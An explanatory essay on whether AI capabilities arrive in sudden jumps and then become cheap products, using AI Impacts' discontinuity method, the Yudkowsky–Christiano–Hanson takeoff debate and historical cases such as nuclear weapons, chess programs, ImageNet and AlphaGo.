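# Do AI capabilities advance in jumps and then become cheap, ordinary products?

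## The two claims and how a jump is measured

One common account of the rapid progress of AI in the 2020s makes two claims. The first is that new capabilities arrive in sudden steps. The second is that each step then becomes a cheap, ordinary product, as rivals copy it, prices fall and software companies build it into programs that people already have. The first claim is about what the best AI systems can do, while the second is about who else can provide those capabilities, at what price, and whether people use them. Either claim could be true without the other, because a capability that grew slowly can still end up cheap, and one company could keep a sudden advance to itself for years.

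Most of the systems in question are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares a network's layers to the floors of a tall building. Numbers enter at the bottom, and each layer transforms them and passes the result upward. During training, the network guesses the missing last word in passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its guesses. Many developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it.

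A capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, and the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the best performance by any model at a given date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, after which the benchmark can't measure further progress. The research group Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model, estimated from results on many benchmarks.

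"Commodity" comes from economics. It means a product, like wheat, that several interchangeable suppliers offer and sell mainly on price.

### The size of a jump

Any improvement looks sudden on the day of its release, so the word "jump" needs a yardstick. The usual one comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed past technologies for sudden advances. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above its earlier trend, and sizes it by the years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic:

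jump in years = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the previous record

If a measure was at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and is now at 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

If an AI score usually rises 6 points a year and a new model beats a record set just before its release by 9 points, the jump is 1.5 years of progress. If that record were six months old, 3 of the 9 points would be expected from the trend, and the jump would be the remaining 6 points, or one year.

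The hard part is choosing which yearly rate to divide by. The invented figure of 6 points is close to a real one. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index rose by 6 points a year among ordinary models and by 14 a year among reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer and first appeared in September 2024. A 9-point gain equals a year and a half of progress at the slower rate, but about eight months at the faster one. The slower rate is the fair comparison for the first reasoning model, since the faster one didn't exist yet. For a model released in 2026, the slower rate makes the jump look too large.

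The measured size of a jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend as well as its slope. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) compares the steamship Great Eastern with warships, which were far smaller. The ship came about 400 years early if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size, if the trend was a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

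The vertical axis of an AI chart can mislead in a similar way. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Ho and colleagues found that this horizon grows roughly exponentially while their own capability score rises in a straight line, so an ordinary year of frontier progress multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. If the best model handled one-hour tasks, the horizon would be 7.6 hours a year later and about 58 hours a year after that. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, these three points lie on a straight line and show no jump. If a straight line is fitted to the raw hours instead, the first year adds 6.6 hours and the second about 50, which counts as a jump of more than six years at the first year's pace.

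AI Impacts handles this by convention. Its researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean toward exponential when in doubt. They mark a jump as "robust" only if the earlier record was regular enough for the new point to be a clear departure from it. Deciding whether a jump is robust requires judgment, probably unavoidably.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, a score of about 162, with a 90 percent interval from 159 to 165. That six-point range equals a year of progress at the slower rate and five months at the faster one, so a claimed jump of a few months on this index can easily be noise.

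AI Impacts set the threshold for a substantial discontinuity at ten years of progress, and for a large one at a hundred. Hardly anything in the recent AI record could meet even the lower threshold. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier of the ECI rose by 36 points, or six years of progress at the slower rate, and that took dozens of releases from several companies. A single model would have had to raise it by about 60 points to count as a substantial discontinuity. Arguments over jumps in AI are therefore mostly about months of progress, or a year or two, and a release can surprise everyone in the field without coming near AI Impacts' lower threshold.

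AI Impacts leaves a measure's first move from zero out of its count, because every measure that starts at zero has one. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world once went from zero to one, which by this arithmetic is infinitely many years of progress. Headlines about the first AI to do something often describe this kind of change, and the useful question is how far earlier systems had got on some broader measure.

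### Three patterns that look alike

Suppose the invented score, after its 9-point gain, goes back to climbing 6 points a year. It then stays 9 points above the old line, which puts it 1.5 years ahead of schedule. This is a level shift. Now suppose there was no sudden gain, but the pace doubled to 12 points a year. This is a slope change. Eighteen months after the break, the score is 9 points above the old line in both cases. After three years, it is still 9 points above with the level shift, but 18 points above with the slope change.

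Only the level shift is a jump in the strict sense. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* draws a similar distinction between discontinuous progress and progress that is fast but continuous. A jump can also be followed by faster progress. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts found that the annual increase in the record then went from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

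In a third pattern, skill improves at a constant rate, without a break, and crosses a line that people care about. Chess is the standard example. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes an essay according to which chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year for forty years (Elo is the rating system that turns differences in strength into expected results), while grandmasters went from winning 90 percent of their games against computers in 2000 to losing 90 percent ten years later. These numbers don't quite fit together, because under the Elo formula, leaving draws aside, a swing that wide takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at that pace. Progress wasn't perfectly even either, since AI Impacts finds a jump of a bit over five years in the 2007 chess ratings. But steady gains can still change results quickly. A 50-point gain lifts a program's expected score from 3 percent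 to 4 when it trails its opponent by 600 points, but from 50 percent to 57 when the two are level. jzhao.xyz's *Step changes from steady progress* describes the general pattern, in which results against a fixed reference follow an S-curve, so they barely change during years of steady improvement and then shift most of the way in a short period.

If a step in the win rate is only a threshold crossing, it disappears when the underlying rating is plotted instead. Telling a level shift from a slope change requires several releases on each side of the suspected break. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems choose research experiments, tries every release date that leaves at least three models before it and three after, fits a separate line to each side, and places the break where the two lines fit the data better than a single line by the widest margin. AI Impacts generally waits for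 the third point before it accepts a new, faster trend.

Moving sooner raises the risk of a false alarm. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress that suddenly doubled in pace, and under moderate noise their method detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

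A good fit to past data doesn't settle the question either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning, instead of METR's single exponential. The paper's curves flatten in the near future unless another breakthrough of the same size occurs, while METR's keeps steepening. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test, fitting eight candidate curves to the early part of a record and comparing how well each predicts the later part. One candidate fits a separate line to reasoning models, which allows the level and slope to change at once. The analysis also guards against mistaking a company's more frequent model releases for faster progress.

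All of this concerns totals, which can change smoothly even when their parts change abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, points out that a model may acquire many abilities abruptly, at different moments, while its average error falls smoothly. Anyone who says that AI advances in jumps should therefore specify whether they mean a single skill or the whole index.

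### From a capability to an ordinary product

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to other developers, into products and into regular use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods, innovation (the development of products), adoption and diffusion, each with a different speed. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, gives an example from law in which a new language model is an invention, a research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms start using the tool widely.

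The commodity claim needs finer divisions near the start of that sequence. Four events matter, and each can have a date:

1. Another developer matches the capability. The time between the original model and the match is the catch-up lag.
2. The capability gets cheap, meaning that the price of the same level of performance, from whoever sells it, falls to a small fraction of what it was.
3. A company builds it into a product, so that people can use it without choosing or even noticing a model.
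4. People use it regularly. A single trial doesn't count.

The first date is the easiest to find. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and the first model from another company to reach that level in Epoch AI's table was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, a little over three months later. Finding the other dates requires price lists, product announcements, surveys and usage records. The dates can fall out of order, since a company can build an expensive model into a product before any rival matches it. A stage can also be reversed. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled them for every customer within hours.

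The last stage may not follow quickly from the others, even though software is easy to copy. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can run on any number of machines at once. Each of those machines already has a slightly worse player, so people switch gradually.

Commentators often treat the first stage as if it were all four. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, repeats the claim that the best model's lead over the model at the 90th percentile has dropped from 26 percent to 6 percent, and that this is a sign of a maturing commodity. These percentages are weak evidence that leaders and followers have drawn closer, though they may well have. The index has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues note that adding a constant to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty fits the data equally well. Scores of 150 and 141.5 differ by 6 percent, but subtracting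 100 from both raises the percentage difference to 20 without any change in the models. A narrow gap, however it is measured, is also not evidence about price or use.

The claim that capability advances in steps would be weakened if nearly every release fell within the error around an established trend, or if the apparent steps disappeared in a plot of the underlying skill. A lasting change of pace with no sudden gain at its start would also count against the claim, though extrapolating from the older trend would still be unreliable. The commodity claim can fail at any of the four stages. Rivals might take longer to catch up. They might match a capability while its price stays high, perhaps because every supplier needs the same expensive hardware. Or prices could collapse and companies could build the capability into their software, but few of their customers might ever use it.

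## Arguments for expecting jumps and for expecting steady advance

Most of the arguments on both sides are older than ChatGPT. They come from a dispute over whether "takeoff", the passage from AI that is weaker than people to AI that is far stronger, would take days or years. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects sudden gains, while the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano expect gradual ones. Hanson calls the point at issue lumpiness, which Bergal (2019) explains as how much of AI's progress will come from a few big improvements rather than many small ones. The dispute concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, but its premises are about how technology improves, so they apply equally to the next model release.

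### One missing piece

Yudkowsky's first premise is that a system can have nearly all its parts and still do almost nothing. His example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists at the University of Chicago built from layers of graphite and uranium. Whether it worked depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. Over 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to less than one at a factor of 0.999 but grow to about 22 million at 1.001. Yudkowsky later remarked that an almost-working reactor did exist before the working one, but only by about an hour.

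His second premise is that intelligence has a threshold like this, and his evidence is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged recently by evolutionary standards, and natural selection adds genes slowly, so a fairly small change must have produced many new abilities at once. Yudkowsky concludes that AI developers could find a similar change. The system just before that change might contain 95 percent of the technology but have far less than 95 percent of the effect.

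Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability. A trait that isn't selected for can increase suddenly as a side effect, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness and should produce partial versions of a capability before the full one. AI Impacts adds that people may owe their success less to individual brainpower than to language and the sharing of inventions. Yudkowsky answers that a small step with a large effect existed, whatever evolution was selecting for. He has a point, but he concedes that this is a sample of one, from a process very unlike human thought. It doesn't settle whether developers would reach that step from systems that were much less capable or almost as capable.

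AI Impacts' list of eleven reasons to expect a large discontinuity near AGI includes two arguments related to this one. The first is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the gains at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. The second is that if a modestly larger brain separates humans from apes, more computing hardware might bring outsized gains. But then developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware by the time they reached any given level of capability, because they wouldn't leave a cheap improvement until last.

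*Foom and Doom 1*, a recent restatement of the case for a missing insight, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Its examples of inventions that could have come years earlier include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are real cases, but rival companies were not spending billions to develop any of them, as they are with AI.

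### Changes of method

Some changes of method can't be made gradually. The aeroplane, for example, didn't come from small adjustments to carriages. The usual example in AI is the transformer, because a network either uses this design, which underlies today's language models, or doesn't.

The transformer is weaker evidence for jumps than it may seem. Attention, its core mechanism, lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to the others, and it had already improved machine translation three years before the transformer appeared. Older designs also improved predictably with scale. On a graph of how well the best models predicted text over time, the transformer's arrival shows at most a change in slope.

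Performance can improve steadily even when the underlying design changes sharply, because a new method usually starts out worse than the mature one it will replace. People switch when the new method is slightly better, so the best available performance doesn't jump. The first cars, for example, were only a little better than horses. Neural machine translation is a partial exception, since it quickly overtook the older hand-designed systems from about 2014.

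An algorithm can produce a clearer jump if it changes how the amount of work grows with the size of a problem. For a million items, a method that needs *n*² operations takes a trillion of them, and one that needs *n* log₂ *n* takes about 20 million. That is a 50,000-fold reduction, and there may be no method in between. But a well-studied problem seldom allows more than one or two such reductions, and the gains after those are small. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, competitors cut the time fifteenfold with 21 separate innovations, which reduced it by an average of about 12 percent each. One or two may have contributed much more than the average, but researchers can find out only by removing the innovations again and retraining.

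### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently capable machine could build a smarter one, which could build one smarter still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its added intelligence to improve itself.

A little arithmetic shows why the size of the return matters more than the existence of the loop. Suppose one unit of improvement leads to *k* further units, each of which leads to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, the total is

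1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain and then dies out. At 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. AI Impacts argues from history that positive feedback is common but very rarely goes fast and far enough to dominate everything else. Someone who expects an explosion therefore needs a reason to think *k* is high and stays high, and AI Impacts knew of none.

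A powerful loop could still advance without a jump. Suppose AI capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on. These periods add up to 24 months, so in this model capability doubles an unlimited number of times within two years. Its growth rate keeps rising, but it never jumps at any moment. Christiano expects something like this, because AI that is mediocre at research should come before AI that is excellent at it, and should overtake human researchers at about the time it matches their output. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a path to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. It describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI's share of human jobs, weighted by economic value, rises from 20 percent to 100 percent in about three years, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year.

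Yudkowsky thinks the loop has a threshold too. A comment on his post *Hard Takeoff* quotes him as expecting a discontinuity "at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory". But some parts of research, such as experiments that need scarce computing power, may not speed up at all. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and the other 10 percent took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Christiano allows for one way the loop could start abruptly. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started, all the postponed gains would arrive together.

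### Copies, thresholds and uneven skills

Several other arguments on AI Impacts' list concern what happens around a new system more than the system itself. One is that a developer that has built an AGI can run many copies of it, especially since the search and training that produced the first one would have required far more hardware than running it does. But the same is true of most software, and the copies normally replace slightly worse programs. AI Impacts concludes that copying can magnify a jump that has already happened but can't start one.

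A new technology might also start high on a measure where nothing had scored before. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and no series of smaller flying machines led up to that width. AI Impacts replies that important measures are nearly always related to a broader measure with a longer history. For example, an AGI with an economically revolutionary new trait would also cause a jump in an older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

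Another argument for expecting jumps is that AI could suddenly become more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than a human worker to slightly better, if employers must choose one or the other. AI Impacts doubts that there is any such moment, because people differ in skill and the gap between human and machine differs from task to task.

The argument from uneven skills is stronger. A system must be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. By the time self-driving cars are safe in all conditions, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer as they spread. AI Impacts replies that people use partial versions in the meantime, as drivers have long used computer navigation. It admits that this doesn't work for every skill, because a human driver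 can't use a computer's reaction speed.

The list also includes a recent case, the game-playing program AlphaZero, which some people consider a jump. AI Impacts had not investigated AlphaZero, but says that a confirmed substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had been trying to improve, would lead it to expect more. It finds none of the eleven arguments convincing and considers the question open. This conclusion is about large discontinuities, which AI Impacts considers very rare in any technology. Advances worth one or two years of progress could happen fairly often without contradicting it.

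### A slightly worse version first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, so the largest effects of AI should follow effects that are already very large. He makes the testable prediction that world economic output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which means annual growth of under 3 percent.

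The second part of the argument for steady advance concerns investment. If spending a certain amount on training would let a developer take over the world, then spending half as much six months earlier would probably have earned somebody a fortune. Investors look for such opportunities, so few large gains should remain unclaimed in a field where everyone is already spending heavily.

AI Impacts gives a hypothetical example in which a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second, while existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. If they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but value for money hardly changes because the better gun costs far more. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. By this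 reasoning, AI benchmark scores could jump while the economic return on AI kept to its earlier trend.

Yudkowsky disputes both halves of this argument. He points out that no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He also thinks investors miss a great deal. Hardly any of the money invested in better transport before 1903 went to the Wright brothers, and important inventions often begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field.

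Christiano grants part of this. He says the Go program AlphaGo jumped ahead by a few years of progress because the problem had passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He expects much less of this where companies are already spending all they can. So the disagreement is largely about how crowded the relevant part of the field is. Frontier language models are now about as crowded as a research field gets, which supports Christiano's view for improvements along widely known lines. But OpenAI was the first to release a reasoning model, so even in a crowded field one developer can bring an approach to market before any other.

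### Many small innovations

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson repeats his view that a sudden takeoff by one initially small system is unlikely "because innovation is rarely that lumpy". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his related premise that economic growth has been fairly steady because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. That comparison favors his conclusion, though, because an innovation can be tiny relative to the world economy and still be very large within AI.

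Hanson separates the lumpiness of innovations (whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones) from the lumpiness of tasks (whether one system can handle many of them). Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Rohin Shah objected that in deep learning, a single system trained from end to end tends to beat an assembly of parts. General-purpose language models have since largely supported Shah's objection, as one model now translates, writes code and solves mathematics problems. But a model that handles many tasks can still improve through many small innovations, so this doesn't refute Hanson on whether AI advances in jumps.

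Hanson also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away and would come with plenty of warning, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. His timing now looks badly wrong, but that isn't evidence against progress coming in small lumps, because many small innovations can arrive very quickly.

To see how lumpiness affects the frontier, suppose a score rises by 100 points in ten years. In one version, 100 innovations add 1 point each at regular intervals. In the other, 80 small innovations add half a point each, also at regular intervals, and four large ones add 15 points each, in the middle of years 2, 5, 6 and 9.

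| End of year | 100 equal innovations | 80 small and 4 large innovations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 23 |
| 4 | 40 | 31 |
| 6 | 60 | 69 |
| 8 | 80 | 77 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

The lumpy path gains 4 points in a quiet year and 19 in a year with a large innovation. When the first large innovation arrives, the trend so far is 4 points a year and the last record is six weeks old, so the jump equals about 3.6 years of progress. Against the ten-year average of 10 points a year, it equals 1.4 years. Both figures are well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, even though four innovations produced 60 percent of the progress.

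Real innovations don't keep to a timetable. If they arrive at random with the same average frequency, the yearly gain still averages 10 points in both versions, but its standard deviation is 3.2 points with equal innovations and 9.6 with lumpy ones. The unevenness has a simple measure:

effective number of innovations = (sum of their sizes)² ÷ (sum of their squared sizes)

For the equal innovations, this is 10,000 ÷ 100, or 100. For the 84 innovations of the lumpy version, it is 10,000 ÷ 920, or about 11, so their path is about as irregular as that of 11 equal innovations.

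Release schedules also create steps in public scores. A company that makes ten 1-point improvements a year but releases a model every six months will raise its public score 5 points at a time. AI Impacts' formula correctly does not count these steps as jumps, because 5 points is half a year of progress at 10 points a year, and half a year has passed since the last release.

So far each innovation has delivered its whole gain on the day it arrived. In practice, developers need time to scale up and refine a new method, and its contribution tends to follow an S-curve. Let a new method come along every two years and eventually add 20 points, so that the average is again 10 points a year. At time *t*, each method has contributed

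20 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)/*s*))

where *m* is the midpoint of its rise and *s* sets how gradual the rise is. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the full gain takes about 4.4 × *s* years.

If that rise takes ten or eleven months, the total climbs in steps, at a rate that swings between about 1 and 25 points a year. If it takes 2.2 years, slightly longer than the wait for the next method, the curves overlap and the rate stays between 8.6 and 11.4 points a year. If it takes 4.4 years, the total follows a straight line to within a fraction of one percent. The three cases differ only in how long a method takes to mature, and all of them depend on a few large innovations. A smooth chart is therefore poor evidence that the innovations behind it were small. It also doesn't guarantee that the line will continue, because the line will flatten if the next method doesn't arrive.

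### What each side predicted

In a long written exchange in late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano had difficulty finding a question on which their views gave different forecasts. Christiano could predict how almost anything would develop. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would soon earn less than $10 million a year and that its income would then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years, or if it had leapt ahead in two and spread to programmers everywhere. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep world output near its trend until an abrupt end, while Christiano expected investment in AI to climb into the trillions of dollars and its effects to spread through many industries first. Christiano objected that a view that allows almost any near-term outcome shouldn't get credit whenever something surprising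 happens.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8 percent, while Yudkowsky had put it at 16 percent or more. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems, under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

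Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit under the terms they had set, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If this were the only evidence, an observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He had also said that it would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to break. In 2025 he wrote on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public AI progress in mathematics had run near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

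So Christiano was wrong about the speed. The result seems to fit his argument about jumps better, because Google DeepMind had announced a slightly worse result, a silver-medal standard, a year before the gold. The frontier moved up by one medal in that year, even though the two systems used quite different methods. DeepMind's relied on formal proofs that a computer can check, while OpenAI's was a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose.

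## The record of past technologies

Older technologies offer many more trends to check than AI does, and between 2015 and 2020 AI Impacts searched them for jumps. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and looking through Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for historical data on measures that each suggested development might have affected. They left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. The rest led to 38 trends (37 by another count), from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

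For each new record, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress as the average from the start of the current trend to the previous record. Choosing where a trend starts takes judgment, and a start far in the past can make a small gain look huge. In 1876 Rouen Cathedral became the tallest existing freestanding structure at 151 metres, less than 4 metres taller than the previous holder. The researchers measured that trend from 10,000 BC, and the extra height equals about 300 years of progress at the trend's average pace.

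AI Impacts' researchers didn't count Rouen as robust. They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but judged only 20 to be clear departures from an established trend.

### The clear jumps

Fifteen events produced those 20 jumps, because one event can break several records at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten that were each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five were each worth between ten and a hundred years: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa.

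Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic of the modern cases. Explosives are usually rated by the amount of TNT that would do the same job. The best rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. AI Impacts treats the earlier rise as exponential and calculates that the jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A straight line through the same data would make it 3.8 million years. The jump is enormous either way, but the number of years means little at this scale.

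The transatlantic flight of 1919 is a more instructive case. The record ocean liner of 1909 averaged 26 knots, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown's modified bomber averaged 106. Liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year since the 1840s, so the extra 80 knots equal some 361 years of progress, or 351 after subtracting the ten years since the previous record. Yet aircraft had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, and Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft kept getting faster while they still lacked the range of some 1,600 miles needed for the crossing, so the Atlantic record reflected all those gains at once. Grace thinks that anyone watching rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the missile jump, because rockets were also improving before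 they had enough range to compete.

Four of the ten largest cases involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and in each, a new kind of machine replaced an old one. Two others followed discoveries in basic physics, nuclear fission and ceramic superconductors. Before finding the ceramic ones, physicists had thought that theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In a few cases, the builders wanted something extreme. The steamship Great Eastern lost money for years, and the German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, accepting poor accuracy and a small shell in exchange for range.

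The kind of measure also made a large difference, as this count of all the jumps, robust or not, shows.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Main purpose of a product, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
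| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Most AI benchmarks are closest to the third row because developers work directly on raising the scores. Six trends are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that jumps are rarer where people are already trying hard to make progress. Grace lists this as a question the survey left open.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to rising 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions, such as the Egyptian pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

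Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, adds that the first version of a new technology is usually almost useless. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. A ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. After the first version, technologies tend to improve quickly. Korzekwa also found that rapid progress often came shortly before a famous invention, which shrank or removed the jump. Penicillin followed another drug that doctors had nicknamed the "magic bullet", and syphilis deaths show no sudden drop when penicillin arrived. Korzekwa presents his four patterns as impressions and gives about even odds that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

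### Chess, image recognition and Go

An earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), found that AI gains were mostly incremental and that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. The later survey included two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years.

The first is the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays chess programs against one another. The top program had 1631 points in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and 2902 in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, a rise of 58 points a year. By September 2008, Deep Rybka 3 led the list with 3238. At the earlier rate, that gain of 336 points would have taken 5.8 years, but it took about two, so the jump put the list a little under four years ahead of the earlier trend.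 AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also gives four years.

That figure exaggerates the advance in software. The association introduced faster test computers at the same time as the new program, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Without those 120 points, the jump shrinks to less than two years. The software did improve, because other rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware also recorded a large rise. *the new chess world champion* (2014) credits part of the improvement to the developer Larry Kaufman, who used test games to tune the formula the program used to score positions.

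Chess later became a poor test for jumps because programs were already close to perfect play. Ed Felten, in a post for Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, puts perfect play at a rating of about 3600 points. When DeepMind's AlphaZero arrived, rated at perhaps 3500, the best conventional program was at about 3400. At 50 points a year, that conventional program was only four years from perfect play, so no new program could have jumped ahead by ten years of progress.

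The second trend comes from ImageNet, an annual photo-labelling contest that began in 2010. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images, while every other entry up to then had mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress at the previous rate if progress is measured by the error rate, four if by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if by one divided by the error rate.

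All three figures depend on progress in a single year, between the 2010 and 2011 contests. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and the three-year figure implies that the best in 2011 was about 26 percent. If the 2011 rate had been 27 percent, AlexNet's score would have equalled nearly eight years of progress. AlexNet was clearly well ahead of its rivals, but it is uncertain by how many years.

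AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was not part of the survey, but AI Impacts listed Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to study (quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*). Without any adjustment, the case for a jump looks good. Silver (2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, reports that the program won 99.8 percent of its games against other programs and beat the European champion by five games to none, a feat people had thought was at least a decade away. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) adds that AlphaGo beat the other programs even after giving them four free moves.

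AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs shrinks when hardware is taken into account. Brundage reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the single-machine version, which looked far ahead of its rivals, used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. With only one graphics processor, it was only slightly better than the best earlier programs. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more computing power than any previous Go program. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 points to well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on a rival program that was improving quickly with similar methods.

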